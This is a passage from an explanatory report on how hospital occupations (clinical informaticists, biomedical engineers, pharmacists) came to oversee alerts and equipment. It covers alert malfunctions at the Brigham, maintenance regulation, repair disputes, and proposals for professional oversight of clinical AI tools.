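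Until recently, doctors could qualify for the examination through several years of informatics work, without a fellowship. This "practice pathway" was meant for people already in the field when the subspecialty began, and informaticists disagreed about a plan to extend it. Opponents argued that experienced doctors had already had plenty of time to sit the examination. Hersh (2022) supported some extra time during the pandemic but acknowledged that it hurt the fellowship programmes. AMIA, the field's American professional association, says the pathway closed to new applicants after the 2025 cycle, which leaves a two-year accredited fellowship as the only way to qualify.

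Doctors rushed to apply for certification in clinical informatics before the practice pathway closed. The American Board of Preventive Medicine's *Exam Pass Rates* shows that 472 took the exam in October 2025, up from 282 two years earlier, and that 343 of the 472 passed. The board's *Letter from the Chair* reports a record number of applications.

The supply of newly certified doctors will probably fall now. The United States has more than 60 accredited fellowships, according to *Why do intensive care units in countries without board-certified clinical informatics specialists...* (2026). If each trained two doctors a year, which is a guess, they would produce about a third as many as passed the certification exam in 2025. Fellowships are also hard to fund, because hospitals can't bill for the fellows' informatics work. Britain and Canada teach informatics to postgraduates but have no national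 board certification in it.

### One alert from proposal to retirement

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert that prompted doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that often disturbs the thyroid. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes the alert's logic in detail. The steps below follow an alert like this one through its life. They combine practices from several American health systems, so few hospitals will follow them exactly.

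1. A doctor or department proposes the alert. An informaticist turns the request into a rule that software can apply: the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year and has had no thyroid test in the past year.
2. A committee decides whether the hospital needs it. At Mayo Clinic, a subcommittee governs requests for new interruptive alerts, which break into the user's work, according to Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*.
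3. An analyst builds the rule in a development copy of the record system and enters the codes that stand for the drug and the test.
4. Staff move the rule to a separate test copy and check that it fires for the right patients. The Brigham researchers recommend that someone other than the builder does this, and that staff also retest existing alerts in case the change has broken one. A hospital can then run the alert silently on real patients to see how often it would fire.
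5. Staff switch it on in the live system. At Mayo, the people who proposed an alert report within three months on its effect.
6. The hospital keeps the alert, changes it or retires it, perhaps because medical guidance has changed or because nearly everyone dismisses it.

A doctor who sees the alert can usually dismiss it for one patient, but it will keep firing for others. The committee or managers above it formally decide whether to switch it off altogether. In practice, an analyst with permission to edit the rule can disable it, and the software may not check whether anyone approved the change.

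Some alerts are hard to remove even when staff ignore them. Al Wahsh and colleagues listed eight alerts that Mayo staff overrode especially often, and an expert panel attributed four of them to regulatory requirements. Those four fired 391,441 times in six months, and staff took no action 89% of the time.

Informaticists can also build a block that doctors can't dismiss with a click. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes earlier work by Procop and colleagues, who made doctors phone the laboratory before they could order a duplicate of any of more than 1,200 tests. Doctors overrode the block in only 3% of cases, and the programme avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. The block is similar to a pharmacist's power to withhold a drug, except that the software applies it to every order regardless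 of anything else about the patient. Wrongly blocking a drug could be much worse than wrongly blocking a blood test, which is usually a nuisance.

### Do fewer alerts work better?

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system.

Mayo had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts in its hospitals in the first half of 2023, and 11 of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95% of the time and the rest about 75% of the time. The worst of the 11 reminded doctors to verify the drugs a patient took at home. It fired 303,166 times, and nobody acted on it 99% of the time. The panel found that it appeared when doctors opened the drug list before the pharmacist had finished with it, so many doctors had good reason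 to ignore it.

The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it, which cut the volume by 75% and made staff more willing to accept the alerts. That would still leave 12 alerts per admission. Only about four of the original 48 were significant, so even if the redesign kept all four, about two-thirds of the remaining alerts would be insignificant.

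It is harder to say whether redesigns help patients, partly because override rates are a poor measure of success. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compared 19 weeks before and after a hospital changed the format of one alert:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Firings per patient | 1.12 | 4.92 |
| Clicks on the alert's link per patient | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Firings without a click (calculated from the rows above) | about 40% | about 86% |

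Staff followed the link as often per patient as they had before the redesign, but a hospital that tracked only the last row would conclude that the redesign had been a disaster. Any harm from the extra alerts depends on how much they distracted people.

A low override rate can be misleading too. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), researchers ran an alert for sinus infections silently, then began showing it to clinicians. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Other care for sinusitis changed little, so the alert probably caused most of the improvement. Clinicians bypassed only 58 of 3,037 alerts, yet 70% of patients still didn't get the best treatment.

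Removing interruptions also has a drawback. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians were much more likely to respond to an alert that interrupted them than to one that didn't, and it advised against disabling the interruptive kind. Informaticists therefore have to decide which alerts should interrupt clinicians. These studies mostly measure clicks and prescriptions, and none shows that cutting alerts reduced harm to patients.

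### Alerts that broke unnoticed

An alert can also stop working. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults at the Brigham. They estimated how many alerts each fault had suppressed or added by comparing the actual count with the normal pattern.

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule did not | November 2009 to February 2013 | 9,774 alerts missing | A researcher, by chance, while demonstrating the system |
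| Lead tests for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing | Researchers, from a graph, after the alert had started working again |
| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade had an unexpected side effect | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users, immediately |
| Aspirin and similar drugs for heart disease | A separate drug database failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users, almost immediately |

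The same alert can fire several times for one patient, so these numbers are much higher than the number of patients affected. The study did not measure whether any of those patients were harmed.

Users quickly reported floods of false alerts, which were hard to miss. During the upgrade fault, the software recommended a mammogram and a cervical smear for a healthy two-month-old boy. But when a reminder fails to appear, a doctor sees nothing to report, and she may similarly not notice what an AI scribe has left out of a note.

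The thyroid fault was particularly hard to notice. Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so their alerts still worked. New patients weren't due an alert until they had taken the drug for a year, so for the first year nothing visibly changed. The alert then gradually fired less often as new patients replaced old ones, but over the whole period it still fired about 70% as often as it should have.

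The hospital's informaticists did not catch this either, though the Brigham had unusually advanced tools for managing its alerts. After the researchers found the first fault by luck, they graphed the daily count for each of the 201 active alerts, and the lead alert stood out at once. Apparently the hospital had not assigned anyone to look at such graphs before.

Other hospitals seem to have similar problems. The same researchers surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 of them had experienced at least one such fault. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing and six through performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every fault before it reached users, and 18 had little or no confidence. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer.

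The later study by Wright, Ai and colleagues collected 68 faults from 14 sites, and users had reported most of those too. This may exaggerate how good users are at finding faults, because the researchers gathered many of the cases by interviewing staff, who could describe only the faults they knew about. When the researchers charted alert counts from four organisations, they found several faults that nobody had known about.

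Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, also found faults in a commercial system. They got promising results from inspecting graphs and from using statistical charts that flag unusual counts. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine more cases. A common cause was a rule that failed to distinguish drugs that act throughout the body from those that don't.

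All of these were faults in fairly simple rules, and counting alerts was often enough to reveal them. A machine learning model could become less accurate and still produce the usual number of alerts. To notice that, an informaticist would have to compare its predictions with patients' outcomes, as the silent sepsis trial in Boston did.

### Authority that comes from the employer

An informaticist's power over software comes mostly from the hospital that employs her. If she wants to withdraw a tool, she relies on her job description and a committee's rules, both of which her employer can rewrite, whereas a pharmacist who refuses to dispense a dangerous drug is backed by a licence and a legal duty. Some problems are also beyond the hospital's control. Wright, Ai and colleagues report that defects in the record software itself needed either a repair from the vendor or a local workaround.

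Board certification adds little formal power. It is voluntary and separate from the licence to practise medicine, so a doctor who fails the examination can still run a hospital's record system if the hospital wants her to. The analyst who edits a rule may have no clinical licence. Losing a licence is therefore a much weaker threat for the people who manage this software than for a pharmacist who supplies the wrong drug.

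Hospitals may even be unable to find out who changed an alert. When the Brigham researchers investigated the lead alert, the log that staff kept by hand showed no changes since 2006, and a software fault kept the automatic log from showing the order or dates of the edits. The researchers had to restore old backup tapes to see what had changed, and they never learned why it was changed. Somebody had also repaired the alert in 2011 without recording the repair.

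Informaticists may have to answer for whether staff use the software as well as whether it is safe. AMIA tells employers that certified informaticists can align technology investments with the organisation's strategy and guide the responsible introduction of generative AI. Hospitals already seem to treat informaticists as the people to ask about AI. In *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025), a survey of American health systems, half of the respondents were chief medical, health or clinical information officers.

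These duties often fit together, since doctors are more likely to use software that works well. They conflict when a tool the hospital has paid for turns out to work poorly. Britain's health service asks for a named clinical safety officer, but an American hospital can leave both duties with one person. An informaticist who has spent a year persuading sceptical doctors to trust a sepsis model may have to tell them, and the executives who bought it, that most of its alerts are false.

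## How did biomedical engineers come to control the safety of medical equipment?

Biomedical engineers look after a hospital's physical devices, such as ventilators, defibrillators and infusion pumps. Like informaticists, they work for the hospital and mostly do system-level oversight. But accreditors and government agencies require hospitals to maintain their equipment and keep maintenance records, so a hospital can't choose to skip this work. In the United States, the people who manage it usually call themselves clinical engineers, and biomedical equipment technicians do most of the testing and repairs.

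### The electrocution scare

Few American hospitals had engineers in the early 1960s. Manufacturers did almost all the servicing of medical equipment, and hospitals struggled to get manuals and spare parts, according to *40 Years of People, Progress, and Patient Safety* (Williams and Larrick, 2007). The book is the official history of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which promoted the new occupation, so it tells the story from the engineers' side. William Staewen, who set up an engineering service at a Baltimore hospital in 1962, had to build his own test equipment. He sometimes tested electrosurgical units, which cut tissue with an electric current, on a steak from the hospital kitchen.

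Meanwhile, doctors were connecting patients to more and more electrical equipment. Skin provides most of the body's resistance to current, but a wire or catheter leading into a vein bypasses it. A current leaking from a faulty monitor could then disrupt the heartbeat and kill the patient, even if a nurse who touched the same monitor felt only a tickle. The death might look like an ordinary cardiac arrest, so nobody knew how often this happened.

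Carl Walter, a well-known Boston surgeon, said that 1,200 hospital patients a year were electrocuted. According to Electronics World's *Mac's Service Shop* (1969), he attributed the figure to an insurance company actuary who had made a computer study. An American Medical Association spokesman thought the true figure was about 25. Ralph Nader, the consumer campaigner, published Walter's figure in the Ladies Home Journal in 1971 and later raised it to 5,000. His article also quoted an engineer on AAMI's electrical safety subcommittee who believed the true number might be ten times Walter's, according to Pronk Technologies (2019), which makes test equipment.

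The estimates ranged from 25 deaths a year to 12,000, and the most famous one came from an unnamed actuary by way of Walter. More than a decade later, John Bruner, an anaesthetist at Walter's hospital, and Paul Leonard wrote, "The 5,000 bodies were never found because there weren't any." The hazard was real, and some patients may well have died from it, but the evidence never supported numbers like Nader's.

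Hospitals had acted long before then. Many set up their first equipment departments, where the technicians' basic task was to measure the current leaking from every device used on patients, according to TechNation, a trade magazine. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) wrote standards for the tests, and in the 1970s the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, began to require electrical safety inspections. Public fear helped the engineers get their jobs without proof that they would help patients, just as a sympathetic chief of surgery helped the San Francisco pharmacists.

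### The life of an infusion pump

In some hospitals, engineers have a say in buying medical equipment. At Carolinas HealthCare System, for example, the director of clinical engineering had to approve every purchase, and engineers checked in every device that arrived, including those on loan (IAEI Magazine's *Warning*).

The first check is acceptance testing. An engineer might set the pump to deliver 100 millilitres an hour, measure what comes out, block the tube to see whether the alarm sounds, and test for leakage current. If the pump passes, it goes onto the hospital's inventory with its model, serial number and maintenance schedule.

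The pump then comes back for maintenance, typically once a year. Many hospitals set the schedule by scoring each type of device. In the version used in *Two Different Maintenance Strategies in the Hospital Environment*, a device gets up to 10 points for how vital its function is, up to 5 for the harm a failure could do, and up to 5 for how much maintenance it needs.

Engineers can only maintain a pump if the ward gives it up. *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* describes a hospital where wards sometimes kept pumps that seemed to work instead of sending them for routine maintenance and updates. Staff had reason to do this, because repairs took a long time and they couldn't count on getting a pump when they needed one.

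Recalls are common too. The same paper reports that infusion pumps accounted for 10 of 32 device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2020. When a recall notice arrives, engineers use the inventory to find the affected pumps, then repair them, update their software or send them back.

If a patient receives too much painkiller from a pump, ward staff should set the pump aside with its tubing and settings untouched so that an engineer can read its event log and measure its flow. Engineers often find nothing wrong. The trade magazine 24×7, which is for people who service hospital equipment, reports that "no trouble found" is much more common than an incident serious enough for mandatory reporting, and that "no trouble found" cases need further investigation. A pump that passes every test may still have buttons that make it easy to enter ten times the intended dose, and the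 engineer needs to talk to the nurse who programmed it to discover that.

Finally, engineers take the pump out of use when they can't repair it or the manufacturer stops supporting it. While the pump is in their workshop, nobody can use it until they release it, which gives them a power like the pharmacist's. They have less power over equipment that doctors don't want to give up. Bob Stiefel, who started in the mid-1960s, recalled that hospitals sometimes had to wait for older doctors to retire before replacing a heart catheter system those doctors strongly preferred.

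### Reporting, payment and maintenance schedules

In 1976, Congress gave the FDA the power to review medical devices before they went on sale. The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that may have involved a device. FDA's *Report on the Quality, Safety, and Effectiveness of Servicing of Medical Devices* (2018) explains that a hospital must tell both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, and must tell the manufacturer if it may have contributed to a serious injury. Nursing homes and outpatient clinics have the same duty, but doctors' offices do not.

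The law made the hospital accountable rather than the engineer, but it still strengthened the engineers' position because someone has to work out whether the device was at fault. The reports are less useful for judging the engineers' own work, since most don't record who last serviced the device or when.

Medicare has more leverage, because few American hospitals could survive without its payments. To receive them, a hospital must keep its equipment acceptably safe, and either a state agency or an approved accreditor such as the Joint Commission checks that it does. In December 2011, the agency that runs Medicare (CMS) told hospitals to follow manufacturers' maintenance methods. The clinical engineer Wang (2012) explains that hospitals could still service non-critical equipment less often than the manufacturer recommended if they had evidence to support doing so. They couldn't do this for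 critical equipment, but CMS didn't define "critical".

Engineers had spent decades developing their own schedules, and they lobbied hard against the rule. In 2013, CMS let hospitals depart from manufacturers' methods as well as their schedules, under an alternate equipment management programme. Hospitals must still follow the manufacturer for imaging equipment, medical lasers, and new equipment without enough maintenance history. In the new memo, CMS also conceded that hospitals can't always obtain manufacturers' recommendations (24×7 (2013)).

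The 2013 rule reserves a decision for engineers, and informaticists have no equivalent. Only "qualified personnel" may judge that a different way of maintaining a device is safe, and the hospital must document the reasons. An executive who wanted to halve infusion pump maintenance to save money would need a qualified person to justify it, although that person may report to the executive.

Binseng Wang objected in 24×7 (2016) that the rule holds hospitals to a higher standard than manufacturers. A hospital has to show that its alternative schedule is safe and effective, but the FDA doesn't ask manufacturers to prove the same about the maintenance they recommend.

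The Joint Commission's demands then grew. From 2014, it required hospitals that relied on its accreditation for Medicare to list all their medical equipment, and from January 2017 it expected them to complete 100% of scheduled maintenance, even on low-risk devices. Wang (2017) compared this to rating a pupil with perfect attendance and poor grades above a twin who missed a few days but got As and Bs. Inspectors can easily check completion rates, but these don't show whether the maintenance was worth doing. Hunting for a missing thermometer to meet the target also leaves engineers less time for riskier equipment such as ventilators.

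### Certificates without a licence

AAMI created an examination for technicians in 1971, and 11 people had passed it by April 1972. It started certifying clinical engineers in 1974, choosing the first six for their reputations. Those six then set the requirements for everyone else. AAMI certified more than 400 clinical engineers over the next 25 years. In its 2005 salary survey, certified respondents earned 5.7% more than the rest, though some of that difference may reflect greater experience.

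Certification is voluntary. According to the FDA, nearly all states regulate the servicing of equipment that emits radiation, such as X-ray machines, but generally not the servicing of other devices. Someone with no certificate can therefore repair an infusion pump if the hospital considers them competent. A hospital can dismiss an engineer whose careless repair injures a patient, but there is generally no licensing board to stop another hospital from hiring the same person.

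Japan has licensed clinical engineers nationally since 1988, according to *Need for Improvements in Medical Device Management in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. These engineers also operate equipment such as dialysis machines during treatment, which gives the state a stronger reason to license them. Since 2007, Japanese hospitals have had to appoint a medical device safety manager.

### Who may repair the machine?

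David McCanna, a hospital technician in the 1960s, recalled that he and his colleagues often had to convince a salesman that they were qualified to repair a machine. Manufacturers, hospital engineers and independent service companies still argue about who is qualified. Manufacturers and independent companies both earn money from servicing. Manufacturers say outsiders may lack training and use poor parts. Independent companies say their staff are at least as skilled, and that manufacturers make good repairs harder by withholding manuals, parts and training.

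The FDA has repeatedly avoided deciding whether to regulate independent servicers. In 1996 it left them out of its quality rules for manufacturers, citing "competitive and other issues", although it believed that they met the legal definition of a manufacturer. It considered the question again in 1997 but never wrote a rule. When it asked for comments in 2016, it received 186, some of them alarming. According to one, an outside repairer had fitted an infusion pump with another company's parts, and the pump delivered an uncontrolled flow that seriously harmed a patient. According to another, a manufacturer had maintained its own anaesthesia machines so badly that mould grew in the breathing circuits. The FDA did not confirm either account.

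In a 2018 report, the FDA concluded that the evidence was too weak to show whether servicing posed a widespread danger. It found that many manufacturers and independent companies serviced devices well, and that American healthcare depended on the independents. Most of the complaints about bad servicing concerned "remanufacturing", which means changing a device enough to significantly alter its performance, safety specifications or intended use. The distinction matters commercially because a company that remanufactures a device has to meet the same rules as its original maker. In 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on how to distinguish remanufacturing from servicing.

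Manufacturers wanted more federal oversight of independent servicers. In *Third Party Servicing Q and A*, a document submitted to Vermont's legislature, Tremble (2018) argued that these servicers should have to register with the FDA and report data to it, and that states should stay out of the matter. Several states were then considering "right to repair" bills that would make manufacturers share manuals, parts and diagnostic tools. New York's bill excluded medical devices covered by federal law.

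Control over repairs depends heavily on access. Even a skilled engineer who can replace a pump's motor has to call the manufacturer if she can't open the software that recalibrates the pump. Wang makes a similar point about prevention, arguing that engineers can't work out all the ways a software-driven device might fail unless they have its code. Hospitals that depend on an AI vendor for access to its model have much the same problem.

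Governments can require manufacturers to share service information. American manufacturers of diagnostic X-ray systems must supply technical and maintenance information for no more than the cost of publishing and distributing it. Germany's requirement is broader, but *Maintenance-related incidents for medical devices are being reported more worldwide* (Fischer, 2022) quotes a German service manager who says many manufacturers still restrict information, parts and training to protect their monopoly. In 2021, American copyright officials allowed people to bypass software locks to repair medical devices. They renewed this exemption in 2024, but it doesn't require manufacturers to provide passwords or diagnostic tools.

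### Does scheduled inspection prevent harm?

The leakage tests that brought many engineers into hospitals turned out to be mostly unnecessary. TechNation reports that hundreds of thousands of tests over more than forty years showed that a device that was safe on arrival stayed safe unless someone damaged it, spilled liquid into it or otherwise abused it. The 2012 edition of NFPA's healthcare code dropped routine retesting but requires a test before first use and after any repair or modification that might affect electrical safety. By then, doctors, nurses and safety committees expected the regular tests, and engineers had to persuade them that stopping was safe.

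The case for other maintenance is stronger, because filters clog and batteries wear out. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Framework for Fleet Sizing and Replacement Age* cites case studies in which ventilators failed significantly less often after hospitals introduced routine maintenance. Preventing failures may not prevent many injuries, because a failing ventilator usually harms the patient only if its alarms and other safeguards also fail.

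Few reported incidents involve maintenance. Fischer gives figures for four countries:

| Country | Period | Reported incidents linked to maintenance or servicing | Deaths among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1977–2018 | 18 to 172 a year, depending on the source | Not given |
| Germany | 2005–2016 | 603 | 3 |
| Scotland | 2014–2019 | 18 | 0 |
| Canada | 2011–2020 | About 14 (0.004% of 355,972 health incidents) | 2 |

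These numbers are probably too low. American doctors may not report incidents for fear of being sued, and manufacturers tend to blame the user. The differences between countries also look too large to reflect maintenance alone. Germany reported about 50 incidents a year and Canada one or two, though Germany has only about twice as many people.

Even if the counts were accurate, they would have two possible explanations. Maintenance might be preventing nearly all the harm it could, which is roughly how the head of clinical engineering for a Scottish health board explains the Scottish and Canadian figures. Or much of the maintenance might be unnecessary, as with the leakage tests. To find out, hospitals would have to compare different maintenance schedules for the same device.

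Wang proposes that engineers assign every failure one of about a dozen causes, then check whether the failures that maintenance could have prevented become more common under a lighter schedule. They would also count failures caused by servicing. A hospital with 100 identical pumps would generate about 200 service records a year, which he considers enough, but one with a dozen pumps would need several years of records or would have to pool its data with other hospitals. The method is much better at detecting extra breakdowns than extra injuries, which are far rarer. Wang complained in 2016 that few engineers had adopted it widely. He has worked for a company that services hospital equipment, and such companies benefit when hospitals can depart from manufacturers' schedules.

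Wang argues elsewhere, citing Joint Commission data, that most equipment-related incidents come from designs that make mistakes easy and poor user training, rather than missed maintenance. If so, an engineer might protect more patients by helping a ward choose a pump that is hard to misprogram than by inspecting the existing pumps more often.

### Taking on AI

Engineers' professional bodies now want a part in overseeing AI. The American College of Clinical Engineering devoted its 2025 symposium to AI's effect on the field, including a talk on engineers' role (ACCE (2025)). For its May 2026 symposium, ACCE's *Registration form* described a shift from maintaining devices to "stewarding the cyber-physical systems that power modern healthcare". Part of that programme covered using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, which is a different job from checking AI that advises doctors.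 In Britain, IPEM's *Clinical Engineers* calls for engineers to be involved early, so that new technologies arrive with proper governance and safety assurance. These organisations exist partly to promote their members, and their statements don't show that engineers oversee AI well.

Hospitals may also struggle to pay for the work. At AAMI's 2026 conference, equipment managers discussed how tight budgets, ageing infrastructure and cybersecurity affected what hospitals could spend on AI (Stephens, 2026, *At AAMI the promise of AI meets financial reality in HTM*).

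Some of the engineers' existing work would transfer easily to overseeing AI. They already keep inventories, track software updates, act on recalls and withdraw faulty equipment. Testing would be harder. An engineer can set a pump to 100 millilitres an hour and measure whether it delivers that, at any hospital and without a patient. To test a sepsis score, she would need the records of thousands of local patients and a doctor's judgement about which of them really had sepsis.

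## Do these histories support a new profession for AI oversight?

Pharmacists, informaticists and biomedical engineers can each do part of the work of overseeing a hospital's AI systems, but none of them does all of it. Their histories make a fairly strong case for giving one person or team that job, with the power to withdraw a tool, but a weaker case for creating a new profession. Pharmacists extended an old profession, and the leading informaticists were doctors who took on a second field. Only the engineers started as a new occupation, and in the United States they generally still work without a licence.

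| | Clinical pharmacists | Clinical informaticists | Biomedical engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can stop | One drug order, until someone settles the disagreement | An alert for every patient, usually with a committee's approval | A device that fails a test or is in their workshop |
| Whose work they took over | Nurses' mixing of drugs and parts of doctors' prescribing | Mostly nobody's, because electronic records created the work | Manufacturers' servicing and repairs |
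| Who they answer to | A licensing board, the courts and their employer | Mainly their employer | Their employer, which answers to accreditors and Medicare |
| What evidence they had | None at the start in San Francisco; later studies found less preventable harm | Studies of clicks and prescriptions, with little on harm | Inflated estimates of electrocutions; little since then on whether inspections prevent injuries |
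| What made hospitals pay | Hospitals already employed them to supply drugs | Federal payments for adopting electronic records | Accreditation standards and Medicare's conditions |

Hospitals hired the first ward pharmacists and many of the first engineers without good evidence that they would help patients. Hospitals may likewise hire AI overseers without trials. The lack of evidence is still a reason for care, because the engineers then spent decades on leakage tests that turned out to be mostly unnecessary. The table covers only occupations that succeeded, so it can't show how often attempts to establish a new one fail.

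### How rival occupations divide the work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), treats professions as competitors for work. They press their claims in law, in the workplace and with the public. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, used his theory to study how nurses gained the right to prescribe, and they set out the ways in which a dispute can end. One occupation may win full control. Usually, though, the two sides reach one of five more limited settlements:

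- Subordination, where the established occupation stays in charge and the other works under it.
- Division of labour, where each occupation takes a separate part of the task and neither is in charge of the other.
- Advice, where one occupation may "interpret, buffer or partially modify" what another does. This is the weakest form of control.
- Intellectual control, where the established occupation controls the knowledge but lets others do the work.
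- Division by client, where each occupation serves different people.

The Sepsis Watch nurses at Duke had an advisory role. The Dutch police intelligence officers did too at first, but they later began replacing the crime predictions with their own judgement.

A ward pharmacist mostly advises too, but pharmacists also have nearly full control of dispensing, a neighbouring task. Because they control the drug, they can hold up a prescription without having had to persuade doctors to share the power to prescribe. In supplementary prescribing, a doctor diagnoses the patient and a nurse or pharmacist may then prescribe in consultation with the doctor. Kroezen and colleagues class this as a division of labour. An American pharmacist who adjusts warfarin under a doctor's protocol is closer to a subordinate, because the doctor can withdraw the authority.

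Biomedical engineers split equipment servicing with manufacturers, and the two sides still argue in legislatures over who should do which work. Informaticists met less resistance because computers created most of their work and many of them belonged to the occupation that might have objected. Informaticists are vulnerable because they depend on their employers, a problem that Abbott's settlements do not cover.

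Abbott also observed that professions pass routine work to assistants to keep their own work expert, and *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI. If Abbott is right, doctors will gladly let someone else check every month whether a sepsis score has drifted, but they will be much less willing to let that person stop them from acting on the score. An AI overseer should therefore find it easier to gain jurisdiction over system-level oversight than over individual cases.

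The reason for creating a role may also affect how much power comes with it. Kroezen and colleagues found signs that nurses gained broader prescribing rights where the aim was efficiency. The main argument for AI overseers is safety, and they add a salary, so they may be given less power. This is only a guess, because the review covered nine countries and a different kind of work.

In Abbott's view, a profession differs from other occupations because its members have abstract knowledge that they can use to take over new kinds of problem. A 2019 review that shares the title of his book, *The system of professions*, describes how cataloguing lost its mystique and passed from librarians to clerical staff when it became a matter of following codified rules. Someone who understands how to compare predictions with outcomes can apply that knowledge to a sepsis score and later to a stroke detector.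 But if hospitals turn AI oversight into a checklist, they can assign the work to almost anyone.

The same review points out that Abbott's theory can suggest where occupations will clash but not which will win. The theory therefore can't predict whether AI oversight will go to doctors, informaticists, data scientists or a new occupation.

### What the proposals would create

In *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies*, Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) want hospitals to oversee AI with committees like those that oversee antibiotics. Antibiotic stewards may require doctors to get approval for certain drugs, or review prescriptions afterwards and suggest changes. Algorithmic stewards would make sure that a health system uses its AI tools safely, effectively and fairly.

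Antibiotic stewardship did not need a profession of its own. Maliha, Thomas and colleagues (2024) write in *How Might Antibiotic Stewardship Programs Influence Clinicians’ Autonomy and Organizations’ Liability?* that the frontline stewards are usually doctors and pharmacists. But stewardship did get help from governments. Barlam explains in *The state of antibiotic stewardship programs in 2021* that hospitals must have a programme to take part in Medicare and Medicaid. The American government makes hospitals maintain their equipment in the same way.

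Hospitals seem to face less pressure over AI. *Mapping AI regulation in health care with the Health & AI Policy Index* found that, as of 1 January 2026, most health AI policies were still advisory and concerned with transparency, and few set binding clinical rules. Unless that changes, a hospital short of money can put off hiring an algorithmic steward, though it can't put off maintaining its ventilators.

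Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues (2020), in *The clinical artificial intelligence department*, propose an entire hospital department for clinical AI, based on the example of radiology. After the discovery of X-rays, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania named Goodspeed began working informally with surgeons, and the collaboration soon grew into a department. A clinical AI department would develop models, train staff and share control of the hospital's data. It would test each model on recent data that the developers had not used, then run it on current patients without acting on the results, and only then put it into use. It would then keep checking whether the predictions still matched what happened to patients, and refit the model if they didn't.

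Mathur, Maheshwari and Papay, three doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, doubted that a hospital could staff such a department. *In response to ‘The clinical artificial intelligence department’* (2020) points out that clinicians already have jobs and patients in existing departments, and that any department needs a source of income. The three doctors would start with a centre that draws people from several departments and might become a department later. Cosgriff and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for AI roughly as they pay for laboratory tests. That might pay for running a model, but it is harder to see who would pay for a decision not to use one. Radiology departments never had this problem, because they produced images that doctors wanted.

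The department would also be judging models it had built. Panch, Duralde and colleagues (2022), in *A distributed approach to the regulation of clinical AI*, address this by proposing a new medical specialty with "ultimate accountability" for deploying clinical AI and a separate body to review the specialty's changes to models. They compare this body to the boards that review research on human subjects, which grant approval for a limited purpose and a limited time.

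Panch and colleagues wanted local oversight because they expected national regulators to fall behind. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2020, they projected that the FDA would have to handle 185 AI devices in 2025 and 274 in 2030, and they thought these figures were too low. Under their plan, national regulators would concentrate on tools that act without a clinician's review, serve a whole country, or could do serious harm, and local specialists would oversee the rest.

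They concede this isn't feasible yet. It would also need rules on accountability, shared data, public involvement and a register of which patients each tool has affected. Hospitals usually know who received a drug, but often can't tell who has had "a dose of AI". The register would be useful under any of these proposals, since an overseer needs to know which patients a tool affected to work out whether it harmed them.

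A specialty with ultimate accountability for AI would also need a great deal of power, including control over purchasing. It could hardly answer for a tool that a surgical department had bought without consulting it. The nearest precedent is the director of clinical engineering at Carolinas HealthCare System, whose approval was required for every purchase of medical equipment.

Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, describe a physician who would advise other doctors about AI, much as radiologists advise them about scans and pathologists about tissue. Suppose a hospital has three models that predict lung cancer. One works best with genetic data, another with scans, and the third only in certain groups of patients. The AI physician would help a colleague choose among them and explain how uncertain the prediction was. She would also monitor the models for drift and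 manage their updates.

Mahajan and Bates argue that the job suits a doctor because other people can design and test models, but doctors understand how an output fits a patient's care and preferences. The histories are evidence against reserving the whole job for doctors. Pharmacists learned enough about patients to give useful advice on the ward, and Kaiser's off-site nurses reviewed charts in a programme that probably reduced deaths. Mahajan and Bates would accept a pathway within clinical informatics instead of a separate specialty.

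The proposal closest to pharmacy comes from a white paper for an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026). It recommends a chief health AI officer who would vet new tools, monitor those in use and retire the ones that perform badly, an arrangement it calls an institutional AI formulary. Hospitals would also provide support staff at the point of care, much as ward pharmacists monitor the use of drugs, to make sure that clinicians used each tool correctly and weighed its outputs sensibly in their decisions.

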